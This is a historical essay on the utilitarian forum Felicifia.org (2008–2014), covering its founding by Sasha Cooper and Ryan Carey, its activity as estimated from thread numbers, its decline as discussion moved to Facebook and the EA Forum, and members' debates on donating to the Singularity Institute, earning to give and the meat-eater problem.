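# Felicifia: the founding, growth and decline of a utilitarian discussion forum, 2008–2014

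## How Felicifia.org was founded and what it was for

Felicifia.org was a web forum for people interested in utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. It opened in October 2008 and stopped accepting new members in October 2014. Its members argued about moral theory, charity, careers, animals and the long-term future. Several later worked in effective altruism, a movement named in 2011 that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good.

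Utilitarianism is one form of consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged only by their outcomes. Egoists, who care only about outcomes for one person, are technically consequentialists too, as are prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits that go to the worst off. Deontologists, by contrast, hold that some acts are right or wrong by rule, whatever their consequences. Standard utilitarians add up everyone's welfare, while average utilitarians look at the average across a group and negative utilitarians seek only to minimise suffering, according to *Utilitarianism*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about human rationality.

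The name comes from the "felicific calculus", a method for working out the total pleasure and pain that an act produces. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham sketched it in chapter 4 of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). According to BLTC Research's *Hedonic Calculus*, a person using the method weighs each pleasure or pain by its intensity, duration, certainty, propinquity (how soon it will come), fecundity (the chance that more of the same will follow), purity (whether the opposite feeling is likely to follow) and extent (the number of people affected). The person then does the same for the alternative acts and compares the results.

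### The surviving evidence

The forum became inaccessible in 2018, and Louis Francini has kept a copy of its threads online since 2020, according to *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, a memoir by the former member Jacy Reese Anthis (2022). This archive is the best evidence on the founding. It preserves what the first administrators, Ryan Carey and a member called Arepo, wrote to each other in the forum's opening weeks, and it shows the time of every post and the date each member joined.

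The forum's archive needs careful reading. Signatures under old posts are often later than the posts themselves. Peter Hurford's October 2012 offer to help run the forum, for example, is signed "Felicifia Head Admin", a title he took only later. Administrators could split and move posts, so a thread may not appear in its original form. They also settled some business off the forum. Brian Tomasik, another administrator, mentioned "offline discussions" when he reported that Hurford would take over.

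The threads might easily have been lost. In *Felicifia backups* (2012), Tomasik reported that the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, had captured the site only six times in 2011 and not yet in 2012. James Evans, who did much of the background maintenance, replied that the database was normally backed up weekly, with a second copy elsewhere, and recommended making more backups by hand. Carey promised a backup in March and made it in April, after Tomasik reminded him.

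Much less remains of the site that came before the forum. Tomasik's archive of it is incomplete, so a missing post does not show that a discussion never took place. The later recollections fill some gaps by attaching real names to pseudonyms and giving motives that nobody wrote down at the time. But they are not independent of one another. Carey and Sasha Cooper, whom Anthis credits with creating the forum, both commented on a draft of Anthis's memoir, though Anthis takes sole responsibility for its claims.

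### From blog to forum

According to *Timeline of Felicifia*, an online chronology, Seth Baum published the first post on a personal blog called Felicifia on 3 September 2006 and explained the name's reference to Bentham there. Later that year Baum moved to Felicifia.com, a group blog that ran on SoapBlox, a community blogging platform. Baum wrote at the time of wanting to see whether the energy of American political blogging could sustain a community devoted to improving quality of life, and invited non-utilitarians to join.

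The most precise date for the move is December 2006, but it is uncertain. The chronology lists the month only as "late?". *Felicifia*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, gives a range of late 2006 to early 2007, but one of its footnotes cites a welcome post by Baum on the group blog dated 24 September 2006. Baum may have moved older posts over from the personal blog, which would explain the early date.

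By August 2008 activity had died down, and Baum started a discussion on the group blog about what to do. One option was a new site on different software. In September a member called Jinksy, whom *Timeline of Felicifia* identifies as Sasha Cooper, compared the available forum programs. phpBB was chosen, probably partly because of cost. When a new member complained that November in faithlessgod's *Sub-forum and interface suggestions* (2008) that posting links was awkward, Arepo replied that a rival program, vBulletin, was probably the most user-friendly but was expensive to buy and keep updated, whereas phpBB was free.

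The chronology lists the launch under "October?", but the archive allows a more precise date. RyanCarey's account dates from 1:01 in the morning on 5 October 2008, Arepo's from 10:49 the same day, and TraderJoe's from the evening of the 6th. The software was therefore working by 5 October, although the administrators may have announced the forum to a wider public later. The forum was still small a month later, when Arepo (2008), in *The things that link us*, counted "just a handful of regular posters".

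Accounts differ on what then happened to the group blog. According to the wiki entry, which cites Tomasik's *History of Old Felicifia* (2018), members abandoned it shortly after the new forum appeared. The abstract of that history on the website of Pablo Stafforini, a former member, says the site closed in 2010, after spammers had become its main visitors. The abstract is weak evidence because it is labelled as machine-generated and conflates two websites. It describes a single site that moved to phpBB in 2008 and closed in 2010, but the phpBB forum was still taking new members in 2014. A third date, around 2007, has also circulated, but it cannot mark the end of all activity because Baum was still holding discussions on the group blog in August 2008.

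The first two dates are compatible if they describe different events. Members probably drifted away soon after October 2008, and the empty site remained open to spam until someone closed it in 2010. Consistent with this, Carey moved the forum's new companion wiki to Felicifia.com in July 2011, replacing the old site.

### Who founded it

Arepo is Sasha Cooper. Arepo's profile on Manifund, a charitable funding platform, names Cooper and describes him as "Founder of the EA Gather Town and (much longer ago) Felicifia". The early threads also support this identification. In November 2008 a newcomer called kotuku wrote that jinksy had invited her, then joked to "sasha" about her bridge habit, and Arepo replied with a report on the bridge book he was reading.

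Carey's farewell message, *Drawing my adminsitrative role at Felicifia to a close* (2012), describes two people founding the forum, while the Manifund profile mentions only one. Carey recalled that Baum was retiring the group blog and "was looking for a couple of young upstarts to keep things going". Carey had just started medical school and had only recently begun reading Felicifia. The two successors worked together, with technical support from James Evans and on servers belonging to David Pearce, a British philosopher who had also been involved in the group blog. When stepping down in 2012, Carey told members in *New Administrator* (2012) that Pearce and Evans's hosting operation, Knightsbridge, would continue to provide the technical side.

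Carey's memory of a partnership matches the threads from 2008. Cooper compared the software and wrote most of the early statements of purpose. Carey designed the first logos and planned to test modifications to phpBB. When faithlessgod asked how the program handled links, Cooper referred the question to Carey.

Most later writers name both Carey and Cooper as founders. Anthis credits them with turning Baum's blog into a public forum, though a list later in the same memoir credits all three with creating it in 2008. The wiki entry on the EA Forum also names Carey and Cooper, but it is not independent evidence, because an editor added their names later and cited Anthis. The earlier wording said only that a newer version had appeared in 2008. The revision log shows that Cooper, as Arepo, edited the entry in November 2023 and left the shared credit in place, which is some evidence for it.

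It is fairest to say that Cooper and Carey founded Felicifia.org together, as the successors Baum had been looking for. "Founded by Arepo" is not false, but it leaves out the other administrator, the people who supplied and maintained the servers, and Baum, from whom the forum got its name and some of its early readers.

### What the forum was for

The board for general talk invited members to discuss "pushpin, poetry or neither", a joke about Bentham's view that the simple game of push-pin is worth as much as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. The invitation was also close to a statement of the forum's policy. In early November 2008 Arepo described the hope that Felicifia would be a general forum for people sympathetic to utilitarianism, more than a place to discuss it, and later that month admitted to not wanting to talk about the theory all the time.

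The founders worked out what this meant while trying to write a slogan. Arepo's thread *Felicifia taglines* (2008) began on 29 October with examples from atheist and secular forums, such as the Richard Dawkins forum's "A clear-thinking oasis", and a first attempt, "Where compassion meets logic". Carey thought "compassion" sounded overdramatic and preferred "empathy". Arepo wanted "logic" rather than "reason", arguing that philosophers still disagree about what reason is and that anyone with a crazy view can claim it.

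On 6 November Arepo listed what a slogan should convey. Consequentialists of every kind should feel welcome, since they had no forum of their own on the web, and people with utilitarian sympathies should be able to discuss whatever they liked. Arepo wanted to present utilitarianism as what remains when one takes away "additional bits of moral scaffolding", much as atheists had stressed that atheism is merely the absence of theism. Arepo also wanted utilitarianism to get credit for taking up causes well before the public did, citing Bentham, John Stuart Mill on the emancipation of women and Peter Singer on animals.

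Carey liked all of it but worried that it left out non-utilitarians. Carey argued that they would help build the community, keep utilitarians in touch with other ways of thinking, and be an audience to persuade. Treating them well would also reflect well on utilitarians.

Arepo agreed in theory but thought Felicifia's size made this difficult. Big secular forums could accept religious members, and some even had religious moderators, because their communities were old and large enough to keep the general atmosphere secular. Felicifia had no such community, so a modest number of Ayn Rand's followers, or of people who derive morality from God's commands, could outnumber the utilitarians without planning to. So few people called themselves consequentialists that even the usual small number of honest critics might leave the founders "running a forum on which utilitarian ideas get habitually swamped".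 Arepo wanted members to be able to take utilitarianism for granted and explore where it led, "without having to argue for the basic premise" each time, but hoped to achieve this without banning or excluding anyone.

Carey doubted the danger, writing on 17 November that an influx of non-utilitarians "could be a more positive than negative thing" because opposition would force members to improve their arguments. Arepo's reply that day focused on how people should behave in a given thread rather than on who should join. Arepo welcomed non-utilitarians, but thought that someone who wanted to discuss the consequences of income redistribution or genetically modified crops should not have to fend off a crowd complaining about the sanctity of rights. Arepo also thought that people who did want to defend consequentialism should not face more critics than they could answer.

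Carey accepted this the next day, writing, "Debate needs to be in the right place." Other moral views could be raised for comparison in a thread on practical ethics, but not at such length that they broke up the discussion. The two now agreed on how threads should be conducted, but they never settled what to do if critics came to outnumber utilitarians. With exclusion ruled out, Arepo had no obvious way to prevent that.

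The founders were already acting in this spirit in other threads from the same weeks. In *Introductions, I guess*, Nick (2008), a philosopher working in applied ethics, wrote that he saw no need to choose between ethical theories in most situations, since they usually recommend the same act. Carey welcomed him warmly and then disputed the point at length. Arepo was just as friendly, objected briefly that nobody can call an outcome "useful" without some standard for judging outcomes, and suggested that the utilitarianism board might be a better place for the argument. Nick's account shows only two posts, both in that thread.

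Writing the answers down was another way to spare members from repeating the same arguments. In *Utilitarianism* (2008), a thread from late October, Arepo set out the assumptions behind a case for the theory and asked members to discuss the contested ones in separate threads. Carey hoped the opening posts would become shared work and a permanent contribution. In November, faithlessgod proposed a separate board with one thread for each standard objection, such as the case of killing a healthy patient, so that members could direct newcomers there. Arepo was reluctant, because the main advice Arepo had received about starting a forum was to fit its structure to what people post, and with so few members there was not yet much to sort.

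The members never agreed on a slogan. Carey offered "empathy, logic and fun" in November, and in January 2009 Arepo suggested the more combative "Reclaiming morality from mysticism", though he doubted whether "morality" belonged in it. The thread's last post, in March 2009, lists several dozen unconnected words, including "searchlight", "telescope" and "mumbo-jumbo", with a promise of more.

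## Administrators, activity and decline, 2008–2014

The influx of critics that Arepo had worried about in November 2008 does not seem to have come. Four years later, in Carey's farewell thread, Arepo wrote that the forum mostly needed little looking after and had probably never had a flame war. Hurford, who had joined that July, thought it needed no moderation beyond occasional spam removal. He also remarked that, even among the new effective altruism groups, only Felicifia seemed truly dedicated to utilitarianism, which suggests that its opponents had not taken it over. Arepo, as a founder, had reason to remember the forum kindly, and later readers would not see any hostile thread that an administrator had deleted. But nobody in the conversation disagreed with him, although Tomasik and Hurford joked that there is a first time for everything, and Arepo swore at them both in mock anger.

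Besides general discussion and utilitarianism, the forum had boards for applied ethics, philanthropy and the "Utilitarian future". On the future board, members discussed whether people would outgrow their bodies, live much longer, create superhuman artificial intelligence or reduce existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). The boundaries between boards were loose. Hurford (2012) posted *GiveWell's New Top Charities (And Proposed Split!)*, news of the charity evaluator's changed recommendations, under general discussion rather than philanthropy. Slogans, website news and administrators' notices also went under general discussion.

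Members had limited control over their existing posts. In LJM1979's November 2012 thread *Utilitarianism, Demandingness, and Fun*, a member named Ubuntu tried to delete a reply, found no way to do so, and replaced the text with "I can't delete this?" The original survives because LJM1979 had quoted it when answering.

Carey proposed adding a wiki in December 2010 and announced its launch in April 2011, according to *Timeline of Felicifia*, which also credits James Evans. At first the wiki shared the forum's web address. It suited the permanent, jointly written explanations that Carey had hoped for in 2008, but it may have been hard to find. In July 2012 Hurford, who had been a member for three days, suggested that someone write a plain list of answers to common objections, such as the idea that the economy would collapse if everyone gave to charity. He added that one might already exist,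 but he had not heard of it. This shows only that a keen newcomer could miss the wiki, or that it did not yet contain such a page.

### The handover of 2012

Carey gave notice on 14 October 2012. He was about to finish his medical degree and expected to have less time but more skills and money as a doctor. He left the forum to Arepo and Tomasik and asked for volunteers to help them, including with mildly technical work on the site's code and database, which neither of them knew well. Tomasik told potential helpers that there was little to do apart from backups and spam.

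Hurford offered to help the next day, as either a moderator or an administrator. He had very little experience of running forums, but he programmed as a hobby, knew some PHP (the language phpBB is written in) and was online often enough to deal with spam. A week later Tomasik reported that Hurford would be the main administrator, while he and Arepo would "cheer from the sidelines" and help when they could. Carey made the appointment official on 5 November, and Hurford accepted by asking whether he was supposed to maximise utility by running the forum into the ground.

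Hurford inherited a spam problem almost at once. On 16 November Arepo wrote that the forum seemed to be under siege from spambots. Hurford had no plan yet except to delete the posts on sight. Carey suggested updating the forum software, and Hurford replied that this was on his to-do list.

### Counting the threads

The archive's thread numbers give a rough measure of how busy the forum was. phpBB numbers threads as members open them, so the difference between two numbers shows how many threads members opened in between. Arepo's discussion of slogans, from 29 October 2008, is number 24. The proposal for a wiki in December 2010 is 344, the wiki's launch in April 2011 is 375, Carey's farewell in October 2012 is 742, and Hurford's notice closing registration in October 2014 is 1309.

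By these numbers, members opened about 12 threads a month in the 26 months to December 2010 (320 in total), about 20 a month between April 2011 and October 2012 (367), and about 24 a month over the following 24 months (567). By this measure, the forum did not decline before it closed to new members.

The method depends on thread numbers following date order, and they do in the threads with known dates. Nick's introduction of 2 November 2008 is number 26. Stafforini opened number 640, *Suggested list of readings for utilitarian landing page* (Stafforini, 2012), on 3 July 2012. Carey's announcement of the new administrator is number 748, and Hurford's GiveWell thread of 27 November is number 772. Stafforini opened number 883, *utilitarian.net and utilitarianism.net* (Stafforini, 2013), on 20 April, and members were replying in number 966, *The Humane League new study and funding opportunity?*,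 on 11 August 2013. LJM1979's thread, number 756, also fits, since its last reply refers to 2012 as the current year.

These extra dates allow a finer breakdown:

| Period | Thread numbers | Threads opened | Length in months | Threads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Oct 2008 – Dec 2010 | 24–344 | 320 | 26 | 12 |
| Dec 2010 – Apr 2011 | 344–375 | 31 | 4 | 8 |
| Apr 2011 – 3 Jul 2012 | 375–640 | 265 | 15 | 18 |
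| 3 Jul – 14 Oct 2012 | 640–742 | 102 | 3.4 | 30 |
| 14 Oct – 27 Nov 2012 | 742–772 | 30 | 1.4 | 21 |
| 27 Nov 2012 – 20 Apr 2013 | 772–883 | 111 | 4.7 | 24 |
| 20 Apr – 11 Aug 2013 | 883–966 | 83 | 3.7 | 22 |
| 11 Aug 2013 – Oct 2014 | 966–1309 | 343 | 14 | 24 |

The forum was busiest in the summer and early autumn of 2012, with about one new thread a day. Hurford joined on 2 July, the day before this period began, and may have contributed to the activity. The forum was slowest in the winter of 2010–2011, but the exact days in December and April are uncertain, so the true rate could be anywhere from 6 to 10 new threads a month. The final row is an average over fourteen months, which could hide a real fall during 2014.

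Spam is the main reason to distrust the later figures. Deleted threads still use up thread numbers, and Hurford was deleting many spam threads in November 2012. The count rose by 6 in the 22 days before Carey's announcement on 5 November, and by 24 in the next 22 days, during the spambot attack. If spam explains the whole difference, it was adding about 25 threads a month, which equals the forum's average for all threads over its last two years. That assumption is extreme, since members were also holding real discussions in those weeks. But because spam inflated the count, the figures after October 2012 are upper limits, and real activity may have declined even though the count looks steady. The summer peak is somewhat more reliable because it came before the attack, although removing spam was already a routine chore by October.

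Posts, which include replies, are also numbered in sequence, and until the end of 2012 their numbers rose even faster than the thread numbers. The July 2011 notice about the wiki's move is post 3,178, and a reply by a member called Pat in LJM1979's thread, written in November or December 2012, is post 6,775. The forum took 33 months to reach 3,178 posts, about 96 a month, and then added 3,597 in roughly 17 months, more than 200 a month. Spam inflates this count too, but it would have to make up more than half of the later posts to cancel the increase.

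### The move to Facebook

These numbers seem to conflict with Anthis's recollection that most of the community moved to social media around 2011–2012, the years in which the forum grew fastest. Anthis was an active member and later spent several years as a moderator of the main effective altruism group on Facebook, but he was writing a decade afterwards and his dates vary a little. The same memoir also puts the move in 2012, and says that online discussion largely converged on that Facebook group only in "2014 or so".

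The administrators' comments at the time partly support him. Tomasik replied to Carey's farewell that discussions were "burgeoning on Facebook", and conceded that one could argue a separate forum was now less essential. Arepo thought that some discussion had already moved, and wrote that posting on Facebook was much easier, especially for people already in the habit of using it.

Both still wanted the forum to continue. As far as Tomasik knew, search engines did not index Facebook discussions, and outsiders could not see some of them at all, including those in the main utilitarianism group. He thought keeping Felicifia going was worth "a substantial number of dollars per year" until that changed. Arepo agreed that utilitarianism needed a public presence, preferably one that did not depend on Mark Zuckerberg's decisions, and found topics easier to navigate on the forum. Hurford objected to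 the Facebook group because he thought its members were less keen on donating and less opposed to speciesism, the practice of giving animals' interests less weight because of their species.

Each member could save effort by posting on Facebook, but a discussion there was less useful to anyone who might want to find it later. Arepo saw this collective problem but could do little except express a preference.

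Many members used both Felicifia and Facebook for a while. When Ruairi recommended some readings on wild animals in July 2012, Stafforini thanked him on the forum and mentioned that he had also received Ruairi's Facebook message. The group that eventually became the movement's main meeting place, "Effective Altruists", dates only from November 2012, according to Anthis, so it was not the one the administrators were discussing in October.

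Many older members probably drifted away while newcomers replaced them, since this best reconciles Anthis's account with the thread numbers. Hedonic Treader joined the forum in April 2011, Ruairi and yboris in May 2011, LJM1979 in May 2012 and Hurford in July 2012. Together these five wrote 1,405 posts. Seven people took part in the November 2012 thread on how much utilitarianism demands. Only Arepo had been on the forum since 2008, and five had joined since the start of 2011.

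The wider community was also growing quickly. Tomasik wrote in October 2012 that the utilitarian and effective altruism movements had "exploded" over the previous few years. Felicifia could therefore lose most of its share of the discussion while its boards stayed busy. Anthis was probably right if he meant that by the end of 2012 most people who cared about these questions were discussing them elsewhere, but he was wrong if he meant that the forum had emptied by then.

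### The EA Forum and the end of registration

The EA Forum relaunched on 10 September 2014, with Carey as its administrator. Its web address had been registered in April 2013, and an earlier version had carried about a hundred articles from the Effective Altruism Blog. That blog had averaged only 0.1 posts a week, so it is unlikely to have drawn many people away from Felicifia.

The new site was much more active. In *10 reasons to explore the new Effective Altruism Forum*, written for the charity The Life You Can Save that October, Carey counted 36 new posts in three weeks. *One month in, it's time for more introductions* reported 43 by the end of the launch month, while Felicifia had recently averaged at most 24 new threads a month. The comparison favours the EA Forum, because launch months are unusual and its curated articles took more work than a typical Felicifia question. But from then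 on, someone who wanted to write at length about doing good had an obvious alternative with more readers.

Carey's arguments for the new site were similar to those Tomasik and Arepo had made for keeping the old one. Readers could search past articles and comments, which gave people a reason to write things of lasting value. Comments sat in branching threads, so several conversations could go on at once without interrupting each other, unlike on Facebook. Readers could also vote comments up or down. Carey complained that discussion had been "very fragmented", but he compared the new forum with Facebook and did not mention Felicifia.

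Members of the new forum soon asked what they should still use Facebook for. In the site's first *Open Thread*, Carey replied that most substantial discussion should move to the forum, while Facebook could keep links and practical matters such as finding a room in a strange city. One user reported that several people wanted somewhere more casual, where their comments would not stay online under their names for ever. Carey recommended a private Facebook group. These people wanted to avoid the permanence and openness that Tomasik valued in Felicifia.

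In October 2014, the month after the EA Forum launched, Hurford announced that Felicifia would accept no new users. He was also commenting in the new forum's open thread, in a discussion of how to arrange smaller posts. The timing and his involvement suggest that the EA Forum influenced the decision. By then at least two of Felicifia's administrators were putting effort into the EA Forum.

Spam is another plausible explanation. Spambots need accounts, so turning away new users stops them effectively while letting existing members carry on. But the only clear record of an attack dates from almost two years earlier, and forum administrators have less drastic options, such as approving each new account by hand. The two explanations also fit together well, because once newcomers had a better place to go, admitting them to Felicifia may no longer have been worth the trouble of keeping spambots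 out.

The administrators' lack of time probably mattered less. Carey gave it as a reason for leaving in 2012, but he was running another forum within two years. Hurford was still attentive in 2013. That April he answered Stafforini's question about redirecting web links within an hour and a half, and in August he offered up to $2,000 towards an animal charity's study that members were discussing. These people had changed their judgment of the best use of their effort. Carey had anticipated this in his farewell, where he wrote that the time would come to weigh the benefit of keeping the website going against whatever else the same effort could achieve.

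There is little reason to attribute Felicifia's decline to LessWrong. LessWrong users sometimes recommended Felicifia to readers interested in utilitarianism, which would tend to bring people to the forum rather than draw them away. Anthis describes the two as distinct but overlapping communities and says Felicifia's discussions moved to Facebook. LessWrong did contribute indirectly to what followed, since developers built the EA Forum from LessWrong's code and many of the new forum's early users came from LessWrong.

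The move to Facebook is the best-supported cause of Felicifia's loss of importance, because the forum's administrators described it as it happened. The EA Forum came too late to explain anything before September 2014, but it probably removed the remaining case for recruiting new members to Felicifia. What people wanted to discuss also changed. Anthis recalls that many people who joined effective altruism between 2008 and 2012 were committed utilitarians, but that a far smaller fraction of newcomers were by 2022. Felicifia's founders had wanted members to take utilitarianism for granted, so the forum was bound to suit fewer of these newcomers.

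The site stayed online for several years after registration closed. Anthis dates its disappearance to 2018, but when Francini published the archive at the end of May 2020, he wrote that the site had been glitchy for years and completely inaccessible for only the past several months. Francini's account of the final failure is more reliable because he was describing the recent past. The pages may well have begun to fail in 2018 and come back intermittently before they disappeared for good.

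## What members argued about: charity, careers, animals and AI

A long argument about artificial intelligence began on the forum in July 2009, when Tomasik (2009), posting as Alan Dawrst, wrote in *Charities* that he wanted to start donating at least $15,000 a year and asked what different organisations could do with it. He most wanted to promote concern for the suffering of wild animals, but he knew of no organisation that did so. His other candidates were Vegan Outreach, which hands out leaflets against factory farming; campaigns for less painful slaughter; and the Singularity Institute (SIAI), a research charity on risks from advanced AI that was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

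Threads like this one show what members discussed but not what most of them believed. Tomasik and Arepo each wrote more than 1,000 posts and often took opposite sides, so their views fill much of the record. Members who read without replying don't appear in it.

### Is the Singularity Institute the best charity?

Two weeks later, after much private email, Tomasik was leaning towards SIAI. On 19 July he announced a new thread on the board about the utilitarian future. In it he gave his reasons and asked members to tell him why he was wrong.

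He started by arguing that a small improvement in understanding can overturn a utilitarian's view of which acts are good. This had happened to Tomasik several years earlier, when he realised that animals feel pain. If people discovered that some other kind of being also suffers, and that these beings vastly outnumber all the ones we know about, preventing their suffering might matter more than anything utilitarians currently do. Research into speculative questions, such as what consciousness is or how to judge acts in an infinite universe, could therefore be worth more than acting on present beliefs.

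Tomasik then considered the possibility, which he thought unlikely, that humans would come to affect their whole future light cone, the part of the universe that anything done here could ever reach. That region could hold many orders of magnitude more sentient beings than the Earth ever will. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a large enough outcome can make the expected value enormous even when that outcome is unlikely.

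Suppose, using invented numbers, that $15,000 given to an eye charity would certainly restore the sight of 300 people. Given to AI research, the same money has a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of helping 10²⁰ future beings, each as much as a person whose sight is restored. The expected number of beings helped is 10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵, or 100,000, more than 300 times as many as the eye charity would help. But if the true chance is 1 in 10¹⁸, the expected number falls to 100, and the eye charity does more good. It is hard to imagine evidence that could show which of the two probabilities is right.

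Tomasik granted that SIAI's influence might be tiny and that "friendly AI", a superhuman intelligence designed to be safe and beneficial, might be unachievable. He still thought the potential consequences of success were large enough to outweigh these doubts.

Tomasik mainly worried that an AI could be friendly to humans but have values that were terrible for animals. If its makers loved wilderness, or had not thought much about animal suffering, it might fill the universe with wildlife. Few people shared his concern for animals or the heavy weight he gave to pain, so he thought spreading those values might do more good than paying for research that others would use for their own ends. Research on decision theory, he wrote, "could even be harmful" if people used it to maximise the wrong things.

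He answered that SIAI had no official ideology, that several of its members leaned strongly towards utilitarianism, and that many more were consequentialists of some kind. A donor could also arrange for research of special interest to utilitarians, as he had done. This only partly meets the objection, because a consequentialist may care very little about wild animals. A gift earmarked for a particular project might avoid the problem, but Tomasik was also recommending gifts to SIAI's general funds.

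Arepo made a different objection to the argument in Tomasik's older thread. He thought that errors are easy to miss in long chains of events. On 16 August he imagined a choice between handing a starving beggar $10 today and sending $21 tomorrow by a courier who has a 50% chance of keeping it. The courier seems slightly better, since the expected value is $10.50. But after Arepo allowed for a scam, an accident and the chance that the beggar would find food in the meantime, the expected value fell to $4.37.

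He then did the same to SIAI, starting from the value that its own estimates implied and multiplying by a fraction for each thing that could go wrong. He used a half because AI might arrive much later than expected, a fifth because the staff might think too much alike, and an eighth because rich benefactors might pay for the work anyway. The smallest fraction, a hundredth, was for the possibility that even SIAI's best solution would do less good for the money than work on other problems. Another, a twentieth, was for mistakes caused by using so many "unscientifically concocted" numbers, an irony that Arepo admitted was partly intentional.

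Arepo's 16 fractions multiply to about 1 in 28.8 million, leaving aside a factor about the Christian God that he meant for Tomasik personally. The 1/100 is the most questionable, because it assumes an answer to what the two of them were arguing about, whether SIAI did less good for the money than other charities. Arepo had just worked out a similar worst case for Vegan Outreach's leaflets, so he was not singling SIAI out. He found that what Tomasik expected to buy for $1 might cost $2,645, though he still thought Vegan Outreach an extremely good cause.

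Tomasik replied on 18 August that he agreed with several of the discounts but that they made no difference. He argued that even with a multiplier of 10⁻¹⁵, work on the distant future would be far more valuable than Arepo's preferred comparison, the Fred Hollows Foundation, which treats blindness. That multiplier is about 35 million times smaller than all of Arepo's discounts combined, so no realistic number of ordinary doubts could have changed Tomasik's conclusion. Arepo called this "obviously the key point" and said it needed its own thread.

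Carey thought Arepo had made a strong case, but seemed more worried about the theory's reputation. He told Tomasik he would "hugely prefer" that Tomasik promote SIAI on deontological grounds instead. Arepo disagreed, preferring people to do the wrong thing for the right reason, since they might eventually notice their mistake. Two years later, Carey's remark surprised a member called LadyMorgana, because many utilitarians LadyMorgana knew thought supporting SIAI was a very utilitarian thing to do.

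People outside the forum were having the same argument. In *Singularity Summit*, a June 2010 blog post, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that AI carried enormous risks but that SIAI was not a strong opportunity for donors. Paul Crowley asked in the comments how any charity for people alive today could match even a small reduction in existential risk. Ian Turner answered that this argument held only if the charity working to reduce the risk was effective, since it might bring about the end of life instead. Crowley replied that donors need not be confident of success, as long as they expect the risk to fall on average by more than a negligible amount.

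Karnofsky accepted Crowley's claim if taken literally, but saw "an enormous gulf" between it and the conclusion that such charities are the best to support. He had discussed many proposals and was not convinced that any really improved humanity's chances of survival. It also bothered him that the arguments would have sounded equally good whatever the facts about the world, the plan or the people carrying it out.

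Nick Beckstead defended acting on small probabilities by comparing it to voting. A voter in an American swing state may have a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet few people call voting irrational because of those odds. He found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could lower the risk of catastrophe by one in a billion. Counting only the seven billion or so people then alive, that would save about seven lives in expectation. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* uses an example in which $2,000 spent on bednets prevents one death from malaria. At that price, saving seven lives would cost $14,000, less than Tomasik planned to give in a single year. On Beckstead's figure, then, donating to reduce existential risk does more good than buying bednets only if future generations count too.

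Karnofsky replied that he objected to acting on a story when he had no idea of its probability except that it seemed very unlikely. He did not object to small probabilities themselves, and would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures. Wilkinson argues that anyone who refuses to pursue tiny chances of vast value must accept even stranger judgements, such as treating identically structured gambles differently. That argument helps Tomasik against people who distrust expected value itself, but it does not answer Karnofsky, who doubted that anyone had a probability to put into the calculation.

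Tomasik gave the money to SIAI, but he had committed to only one year. By July 2011 he was giving his annual $15,000 to Vegan Outreach and saving the rest, partly to pay for research on wild animals that no existing charity would fund. He did not say that Arepo had persuaded him. His stated reason for favouring Vegan Outreach was that it makes people care about animals and might eventually make them care about wild ones. This was close to the objection he had raised against himself in 2009.

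### Choosing a career

Tomasik had been advising others to earn money and give it away since he was a student. In a college newspaper article, *Making Money and Making Change Not Mutually Exclusive*, Tomasik (2007) pointed out that charities have limited budgets. If Oxfam hires you as a policy researcher, someone else does not get the job, so you add only the difference between your work and theirs. A donor can pay for work that would not otherwise happen. According to the EA Forum page *Brian Tomasik*, another of his essays was the first to argue explicitly for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income.

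Anthis, then in high school, brought the question to the forum. Posting as WeAreNow in the thread *Utilitarian careers?*, he asked which career would best suit a utilitarian who was equally good at everything. He remembers asking in January 2010. His account dates from 31 January, so if he is right, he asked on the day he joined. The thread ran to at least 139 posts.

Anthis recalls that members outlined three paths, which remained popular categories in effective altruism: professional philanthropy (the forum's term for earning to give), direct service and movement-building. This simplifies several overlapping lists that members posted. Carey's reply matches the three paths most closely. He wrote that as a future doctor he could get rich from plastic surgery or fight infections in poor countries, but he was also drawn to spreading utilitarianism, since persuading just two people to do their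 best would achieve twice as much as helping directly. A member called utilitymonster listed getting rich and donating, gaining influence, and doing research, and counted jobs at aid organisations as a way to gain influence.

To choose between giving and influence, utilitymonster suggested asking whether a donor could pay for more campaigners than a campaigner could recruit donors. Research would come first only if neither donors nor campaigners could get other people to do it as well as you could. On a hunch, utilitymonster favoured getting as rich as possible, preferably in finance.

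Members disagreed about how much it matters whether people like their work. Arepo told WeAreNow to multiply the value of a career by the chance of being interested enough to succeed in it, and added that happy people probably give away more of their income. Stafforini, who regretted becoming a philosopher, thought salaries varied more than people's ability to stay motivated, so finance would still be the better choice, but he admitted he had no data. Tomasik agreed with Arepo and thought people who force themselves into a career they hate will probably not last in it. But he did not think being good at a job was always reason enough to take it. He wrote that someone 50% better than anyone else at packing meat would still earn far less than a really bad investment banker. He had not taken a stressful finance job himself, partly because he could not make himself do it, and wondered whether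 his pleasant software job was optimal "or just selfish".

At least two members found it harder to pursue a high-earning career than the theory implied. LunarLeo gave up such a plan in *I'm simply not cut out for it* (May 2011), expecting to be miserable and fail as a result, and proposed to study international development instead. A year later, in *Burning Out* (2012), redroseoil still believed that the highest-earning career was the right choice but asked about jobs that paid nearly as well without the punishing hours. Arepo had predicted this kind of failure, though two cases prove little about people in general.

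Ruairi raised a different objection, that a highly paid banker helps sustain a culture of overpaying bankers. Carey replied that utilitarians should care about raising the incomes of the poor, not closing the gap with the rich. He thought altruists should join the upper classes and change their giving habits from within.

### Meat eaters and wild animals

When WeAreNow asked about relieving poverty abroad, Tomasik directed him to *The poor meat eater problem*, a thread Jesper Östman had opened on 26 October 2009, the day Östman joined the forum. Östman (2009) noted that people buy more meat as they get richer, so a charity that saves lives or raises incomes may increase factory farming. If farmed animals suffer more than they enjoy their lives, the harm to them could outweigh the benefit to people. According to the EA Forum wiki entry *Meat-eating problem*, the thread was apparently the first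 explicit description of the problem.

People mainly dispute the size of the effect. One estimate cited on the EA Forum is that an extra $1,000 a year for a fairly poor person causes between 1 and 190 days of animal suffering, a range too wide to settle much. Others reply that the effect on consumption is small, or that farmed animals have lives worth living. According to a machine-written summary of Östman's thread, members also considered whether some ways of helping the poor would avoid raising demand for meat.

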